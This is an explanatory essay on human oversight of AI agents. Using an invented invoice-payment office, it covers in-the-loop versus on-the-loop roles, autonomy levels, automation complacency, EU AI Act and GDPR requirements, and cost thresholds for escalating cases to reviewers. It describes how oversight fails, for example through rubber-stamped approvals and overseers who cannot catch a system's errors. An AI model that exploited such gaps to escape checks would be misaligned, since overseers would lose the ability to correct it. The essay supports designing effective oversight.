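# Human oversight of automated AI processes with less routine human work

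## What overseeing an automated process involves

Human oversight of an automated process means watching a system that performs a task by itself, and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. Engineers and psychologists studied this work in process plants and cockpits decades ago. It now matters in offices too, because organisations hand routine tasks to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as files, email or payment systems.

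An organisation that automates a process with AI usually wants fewer hours of routine human work. It also wants people who know what the system is doing and how it has changed, and who can still correct or stop it. An overseer is a person with the task and the authority to do this. But people mostly learn how a process behaves by working in it, so cutting the routine work also removes the usual source of overseers' knowledge.

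### From doing the work to supervising it

A hypothetical office that pays supplier invoices illustrates the change. All its figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Assumption about the invented office | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Invoices per working day | 1,000 |
| Time to handle one invoice by hand | 6 minutes (100 hours a day in all) |
| Share of invoices the AI system gets wrong | 2% (20 a day) |
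| Average loss from an error that nobody corrects | 200 euros |
| Time for a person to review one invoice | 3 minutes, costing 1.50 euros |

A clerk who processes invoices by hand opens each one, compares it with the order, decides whether to pay and enters the payment. She might catch a duplicate bill because she entered the first copy that morning. Once an AI system does this work, she never sees the first copy, and she can learn about the day's invoices only from a warning, report or check that somebody has thought to set up.

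The clerk did several jobs in those six minutes, and a machine can take over some of them without the rest. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision. In the office, software that reads the supplier's name and the amount off a scanned page automates the gathering. Comparing that amount with the order is analysis, choosing to pay or hold the invoice is the decision, and sending the bank transfer is the action. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so the office could let the system read and compare every invoice and still leave every decision to the clerk. They argued that automation changes the work people still do as well as replacing some of it, so they made the effect on those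 people the main test of a design and the machine's reliability a secondary one.

What the clerk can notice depends on which functions the office automates. If the system only reads and compares invoices, she still sees each one when she decides whether to pay it, though a misread digit will look just like a correct one on her screen. If the system also decides and pays, she sees only the invoices that something brings to her attention.

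### In the loop and on the loop

People often use the phrases human "in the loop" and human "on the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by the human's causal role. A human in the loop contributes something the process needs to produce its result. A human on the loop stands outside a process that reaches its result by default, but can prevent, change or override that result. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch.

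Older scales, which rank systems by how much authority the machine has, do not show this break. At level 5 of the scale that Baum and Laux examine, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. These levels are only one step apart, but if the clerk in the invoice office goes to lunch, payments stop and the queue grows under the approval rule, while every payment goes out under the veto rule, including the wrong ones.

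The overseer's role depends on the process. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. The invoice office could likewise require the clerk's approval for large payments and send small ones automatically.

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop work further, by when the correction happens.

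In **live** oversight, the overseer watches the process and can change a result before it takes effect. The review can come hours after the process produces the result. For example, if an office holds the day's payments until five o'clock and then releases all those the clerk has not pulled out, her review is live because she can still stop payment on the invoice she is looking at.

When oversight happens afterwards, the overseer reads logs or checks finished cases, and changes how the system handles later ones. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who did this for three months on a university statistics course. An AI learning assistant chatted with 159 students, and the tutors read anonymised logs and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not see whether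 their interventions mattered. A redesigned interface made the task more stimulating but did not remove that doubt. Eight tutors on one course are not a representative sample of overseers, and the lecturer had chosen to put their feedback into the model only once. Still, some of the complaint comes from the timing, because a correction made afterwards does not help the student whose conversation was logged.

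**In advance.** A person sets limits before the system runs, such as forbidding payments to a bank account the supplier has not used before. A car's emergency braking is too fast for anyone to intervene, but a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux expect this timing to remain workable for agents whose speed and scale make the other two timings unworkable, though they leave the full argument to later work. Its weakness is that a rule covers only what its author thought of. Their definition partly addresses this by requiring that people can inspect the system's behavior and revise the limits. They class limits that nobody can revise as ordinary design, not oversight.

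A person can hold one of these positions without being an effective overseer. Baum and Laux reserve that term for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and who can substantially reduce the risks by doing so. A clerk who must approve every payment and does so out of habit (a common risk with approval prompts) is in the loop but is not overseeing the payments. Baum and Laux apply the same distinction to European law. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a token human click may be enough to put a decision outside its wording. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, which is harder to fake.

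*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), uses "human in the loop" differently, for any arrangement in which people take an active part, whether by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. Baum and Laux did not survey existing usage and offer their definitions as a proposal. Their definitions are useful because anyone can apply them to a real system by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

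The same person often helps run a process and oversees it. Mitchell and colleagues describe how the user of an agent pursues their own goal with it while approving its steps and judging whether those steps are safe. Baum and Laux see a conflict between these roles, since a person who helps run a process has less distance from it. Where no second person can watch each decision, they suggest that someone elsewhere in the organisation review the overall pattern of decisions.

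An overseer's judgement can also become less independent of the system in ways that are harder to see. A radiologist who examines the scan as well as the machine's marks on it can reach an independent judgement, but a clinician who has long worked with an early-warning system may have learned from it what to treat as danger, and would then be correcting the system with judgement it helped to form.

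### Why watching can be harder than doing

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how automation can make the human part of a job more difficult. Bainbridge was a psychologist writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argues that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can, leaving operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that could not be automated. These are mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation has removed much of what a person needs to do either.

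Operators usually take over from automation when something is already wrong, so taking over requires more skill than normal running. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether the fault or their own actions are causing the swings. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator summoned by an alarm has no such time.

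Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments, going back to 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Abnormal conditions must therefore trigger an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself has failed. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more serious problem is that the organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator who is now asked to check it. A person cannot verify the computer's decisions one by one as it makes them, and can at best judge whether they look broadly acceptable.

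Bainbridge described an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She connected this with the value people place on skill. Operators who know they can take over have some confidence in their position. Otherwise, the job is very boring but carries great responsibility, and it offers no chance to acquire the abilities it demands.

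Bainbridge's paper is short and relies more on argument than on measurement. Some of the industrial plants she discussed could also fail within seconds, which an invoice queue does not. An office can usually halt its payments for an hour with little harm, and Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Halting the process gives a person much more time to take over. But a clerk looking at one sound invoice after another still faces the kind of uneventful display on which attention fails, and staying attentive gets harder as the system makes fewer errors. Bainbridge concluded that the systems that least often need a person may need the greatest investment in training that person.

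### Losing track, and ceasing to check

Situation awareness is a person's perception and understanding of the current state of the process they are responsible for. The cruise ship Royal Majesty shows how people lose it. On 10 June 1995 the ship, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran aground east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. Nobody died or was injured, but the US National Transportation Safety Board put damage and lost revenue at about 7 million dollars (*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, 1997).

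The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise industry, reconstructs the sequence. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the satellite-positioning antenna came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. The autopilot could not detect the switch and stopped correcting for wind, current and sea. An alarm sounded for one second in the chart room behind the bridge. The only lasting warning was two sets of very small letters on the receiver's screen, while the main console kept showing positions as before.

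The officers had other evidence of the ship's position. One saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected one but did not confirm by eye that it was the right buoy. Another did not find the next buoy but told the master he had seen it, and he took no action when lookouts reported unexpected lights and then blue and white water ahead. A separate radio-navigation receiver, accurate in that area, could have given him the true position. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's inaction, the company's training and the design of the equipment. The case is instructive for any overseer because the officers neglected to cross-check and the console also showed them a false position in the format they had learned to trust.

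Automation complacency means checking a system less when it has usually been right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they described as the first empirical evidence of its effect on performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the alternating one.

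Some of the constant routines were poor, so a steady record seems to make people check less carefully even when the record is not especially good. When the experimenters tested people whose only task was to monitor, those people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This suggests that competing work is part of the problem, which makes it a problem for an office that automates its invoices so that the clerk can do something else. The sessions lasted only half an hour, so the result does not refute Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

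### What an office can measure

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of real errors or harmful actions that the reviewer detects. The reviewer can be a person or software that checks other software. A false alarm occurs when the reviewer flags or blocks something that was in order. A more sensitive check will usually catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, identified false alarms as a common reason why people neglect automation that could help them. Designers often choose the balance between false alarms and missed errors without considering how rare the errors are. In the invented office, sound invoices far outnumber wrong ones, so a check that wrongly flags even a small share of the sound ones can fill the clerk's queue with false alarms. She may then start to dismiss warnings without checking them, and so catch fewer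 wrong invoices even though the software hasn't changed.

An office can measure the trade-off between saving labour and keeping control by three quantities: the human hours spent, including those spent on review and investigation; the number of errors that get through all checks; and the time until a person knows of a fault and can act on it. An office that reviews every invoice before payment spends many hours to keep errors and delays low. One that waits for suppliers to complain spends almost no time on review, but it lets errors through and may learn of a fault weeks late.

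Delay needs its own measure because some errors keep doing damage until somebody notices them. An office can plan for the steady loss from twenty scattered mistakes a day, but last month's daily average does not help it predict the damage from a changed setting that makes the system misread every invoice from one supplier. Even after noticing the fault, the clerk still has to find out which payments it has affected and have the authority to stop the rest. The delay should therefore be measured until she can do both, not just until the warning reaches her screen.

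## Deciding what to automate and what people should keep deciding

To learn of faults in time, an office has to know which ones can wait, so it has to divide the process into steps and decide whether to automate each one. If the system misreads the amount on an invoice, a clerk can correct it at any time before the payment leaves. If the system sends the payment to a fraudster's account, the money may be gone within the hour. A single decision to "automate invoices" would treat these errors alike, though both can happen to the same invoice.

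### A procedure for dividing the work

The office lists every step that produces a result somebody could check. "Handle the invoice" is too coarse for this, because it covers both reading a scan and sending money. For each step the office records:

- the worst plausible harm, described as if nobody were going to check the result
- whether the office can undo that harm, and for how long
- how often the step occurs
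- whether a person can check the result faster than she could produce it herself
- who is affected, especially anyone outside the office who never sees the system

The office then chooses one of four ways to handle the step. The system can run the step and only log it. It can run the step and report it to a person early enough for her to undo the result. It can prepare the step and run it once a person approves. Or the office can leave the step to a person, who may still use the system to gather papers. Baum and Laux describe a person who approves the step as "in the loop" and one who receives a report as "on the loop".

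The choice usually depends mostly on whether the harm from a mistake can be undone. If the office can reverse a step's errors, the step may run without anyone's consent, but it should produce a report if no later step would expose a mistake. If the harm would be serious and permanent, a person has to act before the step takes effect. Approval works if she can judge the result quickly. If she would have to redo the whole job to check it, approval saves no time and tempts her to click without looking, so the office should give her the job itself.

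How often a decision comes up limits how much human approval is practical. At the assumed three minutes per review, approving all 1,000 daily invoices would take 50 hours, half the time needed to handle them by hand. Requiring a second, separate three-minute approval for each invoice would eliminate the time saved.

Commercial guidance is similar. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts an agent's actions by impact and reversibility into three tiers: autonomous, notify, and approve. It has no tier for work that the agent should not do at all, perhaps because it is about running agents on Amazon's own products. In case the approver is away, AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default, such as holding a payment.

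### The six invoice steps

The table applies the procedure to the invented office. The frequencies, the 5,000-euro threshold, and the rule that the office holds each day's payments until five o'clock are further assumptions.

| Step | Worst plausible harm | Can the office undo it? | How often | Is checking faster than redoing? | Who is affected | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
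| Reading the document | A wrong amount or supplier enters every later step | Yes, until payment | 1,000 a day | Yes, with the scan beside the result | The office | Run silently |
| Matching it to an order | The office pays twice, or pays for goods it never ordered | Yes, until payment | 1,000 a day | For a proposed match, yes; for a missed duplicate, no | The office, the supplier | Run and report |
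| Coding the expense | Wrong accounts or a wrong tax return | Easily until the month's books close | 1,000 a day | Yes | The office, the tax authority | Run and report |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Every later payment to that supplier goes to a fraudster | Rarely, once money has moved | 5 a day | No, because checking means contacting the supplier | The supplier, the office | Leave to a person |
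| Paying | Money goes to the wrong recipient, or in the wrong amount | Until five o'clock; afterwards only with the recipient's or bank's help | 1,000 a day, 40 of them above 5,000 euros | Yes, with the order and delivery note at hand | The office, the supplier | Above 5,000 euros, run after approval; otherwise run and report |
| Answering a dispute | The office rejects a valid claim, or concedes one it does not owe | Partly | 10 a day | No, because judging a reply means reading the correspondence | The supplier | Leave to a person |

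Reading can run without a report only because the matching step follows it, and a misread amount usually won't match the order. No later step would expose an expense booked to the wrong account, so coding produces a report even though a single mistake does little harm.

The office gains almost nothing by automating changes to a supplier's bank details, even though this looks like the simplest step in the table. An approval prompt would show the clerk the letter requesting the change and the new account number, but a fraudster could have written the letter and chosen the number. She can only find out by calling the supplier on a telephone number the office already had. Once she has done that, entering the new account takes a few seconds.

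Paying needed two treatments because it was really two steps with different harms. Offices often discover this when they fill in such a table. The five o'clock release shows that an office can sometimes make a step reversible, in this case by paying slightly later.

Approving the 40 large payments takes two hours a day, compared with 50 hours for approving everything. The bank changes and disputes take as long as before. But if errors are spread evenly, those 40 payments contain, on average, fewer than one of the day's 20 wrong invoices. Approving them protects the office against a few expensive mistakes but doesn't catch the other 19 or so. Whether to review an ordinary invoice is a separate decision, which depends on how the expected loss compares with the cost of the review.

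The assignments also need revising once the system is in use, and frequent human intervention is a practical sign that they do. Herrmann's chapter *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) uses "intervenability" to mean that an automated process is designed so that people can step in and then hand it back. Herrmann argues that intervention should be an exception, and that an organisation whose staff must intervene repeatedly should replace or reconfigure the system. In one of his examples, a system decides that a good is running low, and a person can change the timing or quantity of that order before it goes out, without switching the system off. If the clerk in the invoice office changes the expense code on every bill from one supplier, somebody should change the rule so that the system assigns the right code.

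### Levels of autonomy for agents

Researchers have long ranked automated systems on a single scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For agents, ARC adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the user's remaining role.

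One example illustrates all the levels. A user asks an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the division of work between the user and the agent changes from level to level.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plan and direct all the work |
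| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and carries out its share | Edit the plan and the results, or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking for preferences and expertise | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Supply what is missing, approve or refuse |
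| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report | Read the activity log or switch everything off |

The agent's abilities stay the same throughout the example, which supports the paper's main claim that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent can ask before every action, while a simple one that can only use a calculator can run all day unattended. So an office that buys a better model doesn't have to supervise it less.

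Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given environment. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. To find an agent's level, an evaluator would first run it without help, then add human involvement until it passes a chosen success threshold. This measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, not how much supervision it needs to be safe. The invented office's system gets 98% of invoices right, so with a 95% threshold it would count as level 5, even if the remaining 2% included a payment to a fraudster.

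Giving the whole system a single automation level hides important differences in the invoice table. The office's system reads documents at about level 5, pays large invoices at level 4, and does not change bank details at all. Calling it a "level 4 system" would be accurate for 40 payments a day but would not tell a new manager which actions need approval. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens allowed each of their four functions its own degree of automation, and the same approach suits the steps of a process. The scale also has no obvious place for the payments that the clerk can pull out before five o'clock. She has more power than an observer, who can only stop everything, but the system does not wait for her approval.

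Level numbers are not comparable between scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reproduces levels that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. On their scale, level 2 is "consultant" and level 3 is "collaborator", the reverse of Feng's order, and the titles describe the AI's role instead of the user's. A buyer who reads "level 3" in a product description should ask the seller which scale it refers to and request a list of the actions the product can take without consent. A low level doesn't guarantee careful use either. Morris and colleagues associate even their level 1 with a risk that people will rely on the system too much.

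### Whether adding a person improves the result

The approval treatment assumes that a person and a system together do better than the system alone, but people rarely test this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested it in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, using published experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. To qualify, a study had to measure how people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed on the same task. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

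Because the experiments used different scores, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread among individual scores. The combinations of people and AI performed better than people working alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they performed worse than whichever was better at the task alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, then, letting the stronger of the two work alone would have produced a better measured score.

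The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one group of experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI, though the meta-analysis did not test this directly.

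The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions among fixed options and gained 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing text. That difference was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be zero. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence had no significant effect.

Most payment approvals are decisions among fixed options, so these results are a concern for the invoice office. If the clerk reviews every invoice and wrongly changes one in a hundred of the correct ones, she creates about ten new errors a day. Her review then reduces the total number of errors only if she catches more than about half of the 20 that were already there.

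The experiments differ from office work in important ways, though. They measured average performance, so they cannot show whether a person prevented a rare but ruinous mistake, and preventing one fraud may be worth many small errors. The analysis also left out tasks that neither people nor the AI can do alone. And the results varied enormously between studies, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace.

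Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost all of them new to the analysis. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also included the AI working alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The pattern therefore persists with newer AI, at least in peer-reviewed experiments, which tend to be published some time after the models they tested were released.

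AI agents carried out the search, screening and data extraction for the new analysis. The researchers themselves audited 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call a sanity check. An agent built on a different family of models reviewed further samples and largely agreed with the first agents, but it could share their mistakes. The close match with the earlier analysis, which was done by hand, gives some reason to trust the main result.

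*AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the earlier analysis had divided the work in advance, too few to show a reliable effect. The new finding is still a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways, but it supports giving whole steps to whichever of the two does them better, rather than having a person check every step.

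It also suggests asking, for each approval in the table, what information the approver has that the system lacks. The clerk who telephones a supplier has such information, and so does a clerk who, before approving a large payment, asks the warehouse whether the goods arrived. If she looks only at the scan and the order that the system has already compared, the experiments give little reason to expect her approval to improve on the system's result, unless she reads invoices better than the system does.

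### What European law requires

For some decisions, the law limits the organisation's choice. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas covered. The article would probably apply to an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not to one that pays suppliers' invoices.

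The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the people who oversee such a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on that output too readily. They must be able to disregard or reverse a result, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control where the law considers this disproportionate.

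None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the start dates are now 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An earlier Commission timeline had set them at 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The amendment also relaxed organisations' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. They must now take measures to support that understanding.

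Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, whatever the risk class of the system. It gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European guidelines from 2018 reject a literal reading of "solely", under which a token click by a person would be enough to escape the article. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) explains in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. Somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider all the relevant data, and a person who routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result does not count.

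A process may still count as automated decision-making even if a person makes a later decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score about a person can itself be an automated decision if the score is decisive in what the company receiving it decides.

The AEPD turns these principles into questions about the reviewer. It asks whether she has the power to change the outcome. A prison officer who must carry out a parole decision, for example, has no power over the risk prediction behind it. The AEPD also asks whether she is trained in the subject, whether anyone pressures her not to disagree, for instance by limiting how many decisions she may dispute, and whether she can see the data and step in before the decision takes effect. It calculates that a person who must review 100 reports of 100 pages every day would have to read about 21 pages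 a minute. In the invented office, one clerk who had to approve all 1,000 invoices in an eight-hour day would have 29 seconds for each, about a sixth of the assumed review time.

### When a required overseer cannot correct the system

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that legal duties of this kind can make matters worse. He claims that human oversight does not reliably protect people from the harms of an algorithm. If he is right, a rule that requires oversight leaves the harms in place while removing a reason to object to them. An agency can adopt an inaccurate or unfair system and avoid responsibility for its failures by pointing to the official who reviews its output. People who would have opposed a fully automatic system accept this one because they believe somebody is checking it.

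The argument concerns governments, but a company can make the same mistake. Suppose the manager of the invoice office decides to let the system change bank details after all, because a clerk will approve each change. If the clerk sees only the fraudster's letter, the manager has automated the step because of a check that doesn't reduce the risk. The office should therefore record the worst harm each step could cause if nobody were checking.

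European law partly answers Green, though it was not written in response. The 2018 guidelines do not count token involvement, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively and names the tendency to over-rely on it. A rule that demands effective oversight does not excuse an agency whose overseers are ineffective, but a regulator has to discover that they are, and an organisation chart shows a reviewer either way. Naming the tendency may not achieve much, since people can know about automation bias and still show it. A provider's warning about the bias will not help a clerk who has 29 seconds per invoice. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address system design and context of use as causes of the bias, and they see difficulties in enforcing a duty to make people aware of it.

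The experiments also count against the broadest form of Green's premise. People improved on the AI when they were better than it at the task, as with the birds, although the results support Green where people were worse, as with the hotel reviews. So whether an oversight rule protects anyone depends on the particular reviewers and task, and an organisation can test the reviewers on the task before relying on them. The invoice office could give its clerk a set of past payments that includes known errors, with the same screen and time she would have at work, and count how many errors she corrects and how many correct payments she wrongly changes. If the reviewed results are no better than the system's own, the office has to judge the step as if it ran without approval. For a step that could do serious and permanent harm, that means giving the work back to a person or finding a check that catches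 the errors.

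## Choosing which cases reach a person

A reviewer who passes such a test still has limited time, so the office has to decide which invoices she sees. Large payments always go to her. The rest are similar to one another and mostly correct, so they suit selective review, in which the system finishes most cases by itself and passes some to a person. Passing a case to a person is called escalation.

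### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that an invoice is wrong, and *L* the loss if nobody corrects it. Let *c* be the reviewer's catch rate and *r* the cost of one review. If the office pays the invoice without looking, it expects to lose *p* × *L*. If the clerk reviews it first, the office spends *r* and still loses money on the errors she misses, which adds *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*. The review is worth doing when

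*r* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L* < *p* × *L*, which simplifies to *p* × *c* × *L* > *r*.

The left side of the shorter formula is the average loss a review prevents. Dividing both sides by *c* × *L* gives the threshold *r*/(*cL*), and an invoice is worth reviewing if *p* is above it. In the invented office, a review costs 1.50 euros and an uncorrected error costs 200 euros. If we also assume that the clerk catches half of all errors, the threshold is 1.50/(0.5 × 200), or 1.5%.

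The average invoice has a 2% chance of being wrong, so an office that knew only the average would review everything. But some invoices are riskier than others. Suppose the system can pick out 150 a day that each have a 10% chance of being wrong. Those 150 contain 15 of the day's 20 errors, and the other 850 contain five. For simplicity, the table ignores the separate approvals of large payments.

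| Arrangement | Review time per day | Cost of review | Errors that get through | Loss from errors | Total daily cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 0 hours | 0 euros | 20 | 4,000 euros | 4,000 euros |
| Review all 1,000, catching half | 50 hours | 1,500 euros | 10 | 2,000 euros | 3,500 euros |
| Review the 150, catching half | 7.5 hours | 225 euros | 12.5 | 2,500 euros | 2,725 euros |
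| Review the 150, catching 80% | 7.5 hours | 225 euros | 8 | 1,600 euros | 1,825 euros |

If the clerk catches half the errors in the cases reviewed under either method, selective review lets through more errors than full review. It still costs less overall, because the office saves 1,275 euros of the clerk's time and loses only 500 euros more to errors. To reduce errors as well as hours, the office needs the clerk to catch more than two thirds of the errors in the cases selected for review.

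The reviewer may well catch a larger share of the errors in the smaller pile, because people tend to miss rare errors and one invoice in ten is wrong there, compared with one in fifty overall. She could also spend six minutes on each invoice instead of three. The review would then cost 450 euros, and if she caught 80% of the errors, the daily total would be 2,050 euros. The office would have to test that 80% assumption.

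The choice of which invoices to review barely depends on the catch rate. Reviewing the 150 pays for itself if the clerk catches more than 7.5% of the errors in them. Each of the other 850 has only about a 0.6% chance of containing an error, so a 1.50-euro review would prevent about 1.18 euros of loss on average, even if the clerk caught every error. The choice between reviewing every invoice and reviewing none depends more on the catch rate, because full review is worth its cost only if the clerk catches more than 37.5% of errors.

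The formula also assumes that a review never does harm. If the clerk wrongly changes one in a hundred correct invoices, and each mistake also costs 200 euros, the threshold rises from 1.5% to about 3.4%. At a catch rate of one half, reviewing every invoice would then cost 5,460 euros a day, more than reviewing none, while reviewing only the 150 would cost 2,995 euros.

Losses differ between invoices too, so the office should rank invoices by *p* × *L* rather than *p* alone. If an error could lose 4,000 euros, a review is worthwhile even at a risk of 0.075%. The calculation treats one loss of 200,000 euros as equal to a thousand losses of 200, which is wrong if the single large loss would bankrupt the office. That is a reason to keep fixed approval rules for the most serious cases, whatever their estimated risk.

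### Chow's reject rule

Thresholds for withholding an automatic decision are older than modern AI. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, which poor printing and electrical noise can distort. The machine could either name the character or reject it by giving no answer. Chow assigned a numerical loss to each outcome, including rejection, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss.

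The resulting rule is to reject a case when the expected loss from answering is at least the cost of rejecting it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the threshold for the probability of error as (*w*ᵣ − *w*꜀)/(*w*ₑ − *w*꜀), where *w*ᵣ, *w*꜀ and *w*ₑ are the costs of rejecting a case, getting it right and getting it wrong. If a correct payment costs nothing, a rejection costs 1.50 euros and an error costs 200 euros, the threshold is 0.75%. This is half the office's figure because treating the cost of rejection as fixed at 1.50 euros means assuming that the clerk then corrects every error, while the office's formula allows for a clerk who misses some.

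Chow later worked out how errors fall as a machine rejects more cases. According to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), the first rejections remove the most error and later ones remove less and less. The invented office shows a crude version of this pattern. With a catch rate of one half, reviewing the first 150 invoices removes 7.5 errors, and reviewing the other 850 removes 2.5 more.

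### Estimating the chance of error

This only works if the office can estimate *p* for each invoice. Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each result. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so about 90% of the invoices marked 90% certain should be correct. The office can check this by running the system on past invoices with known answers, grouping them by score and counting the errors in each group. If 4% of the invoices marked 99% certain are wrong, the office should treat that score as a 4% risk of error. The office can also ask a language model for a confidence score, but the model generates that number like the rest of its output, so it needs the same check.

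Checking calibration takes many invoices when the threshold is this low. A group of 100 invoices with a true risk of 1.5% has a 22% chance of containing no errors. A group of 1,000 should contain about 15, but chance alone could easily produce 8 or 22. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a case falls on. The clerk will review an invoice whether its risk is 10% or 20%, so the office can concentrate on getting the estimates right near 1.5%.

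Calibration alone is not enough, though. If 2% of invoices had problems, a system that gave every invoice a 2% risk would be calibrated on average but useless for choosing which ones a person should check.

The office could instead have two systems read each invoice and send the clerk the ones they disagree on. Suppose each system gets 20 invoices a day wrong, and they make the same mistake on 10 of them. They will disagree on about 20 invoices, and the first system will be wrong on half of these. The clerk gets a short queue with many errors in it, but doesn't see the 10 shared mistakes. Two systems that learned from similar data, or that work from the same bad scan, may share many more of their mistakes.

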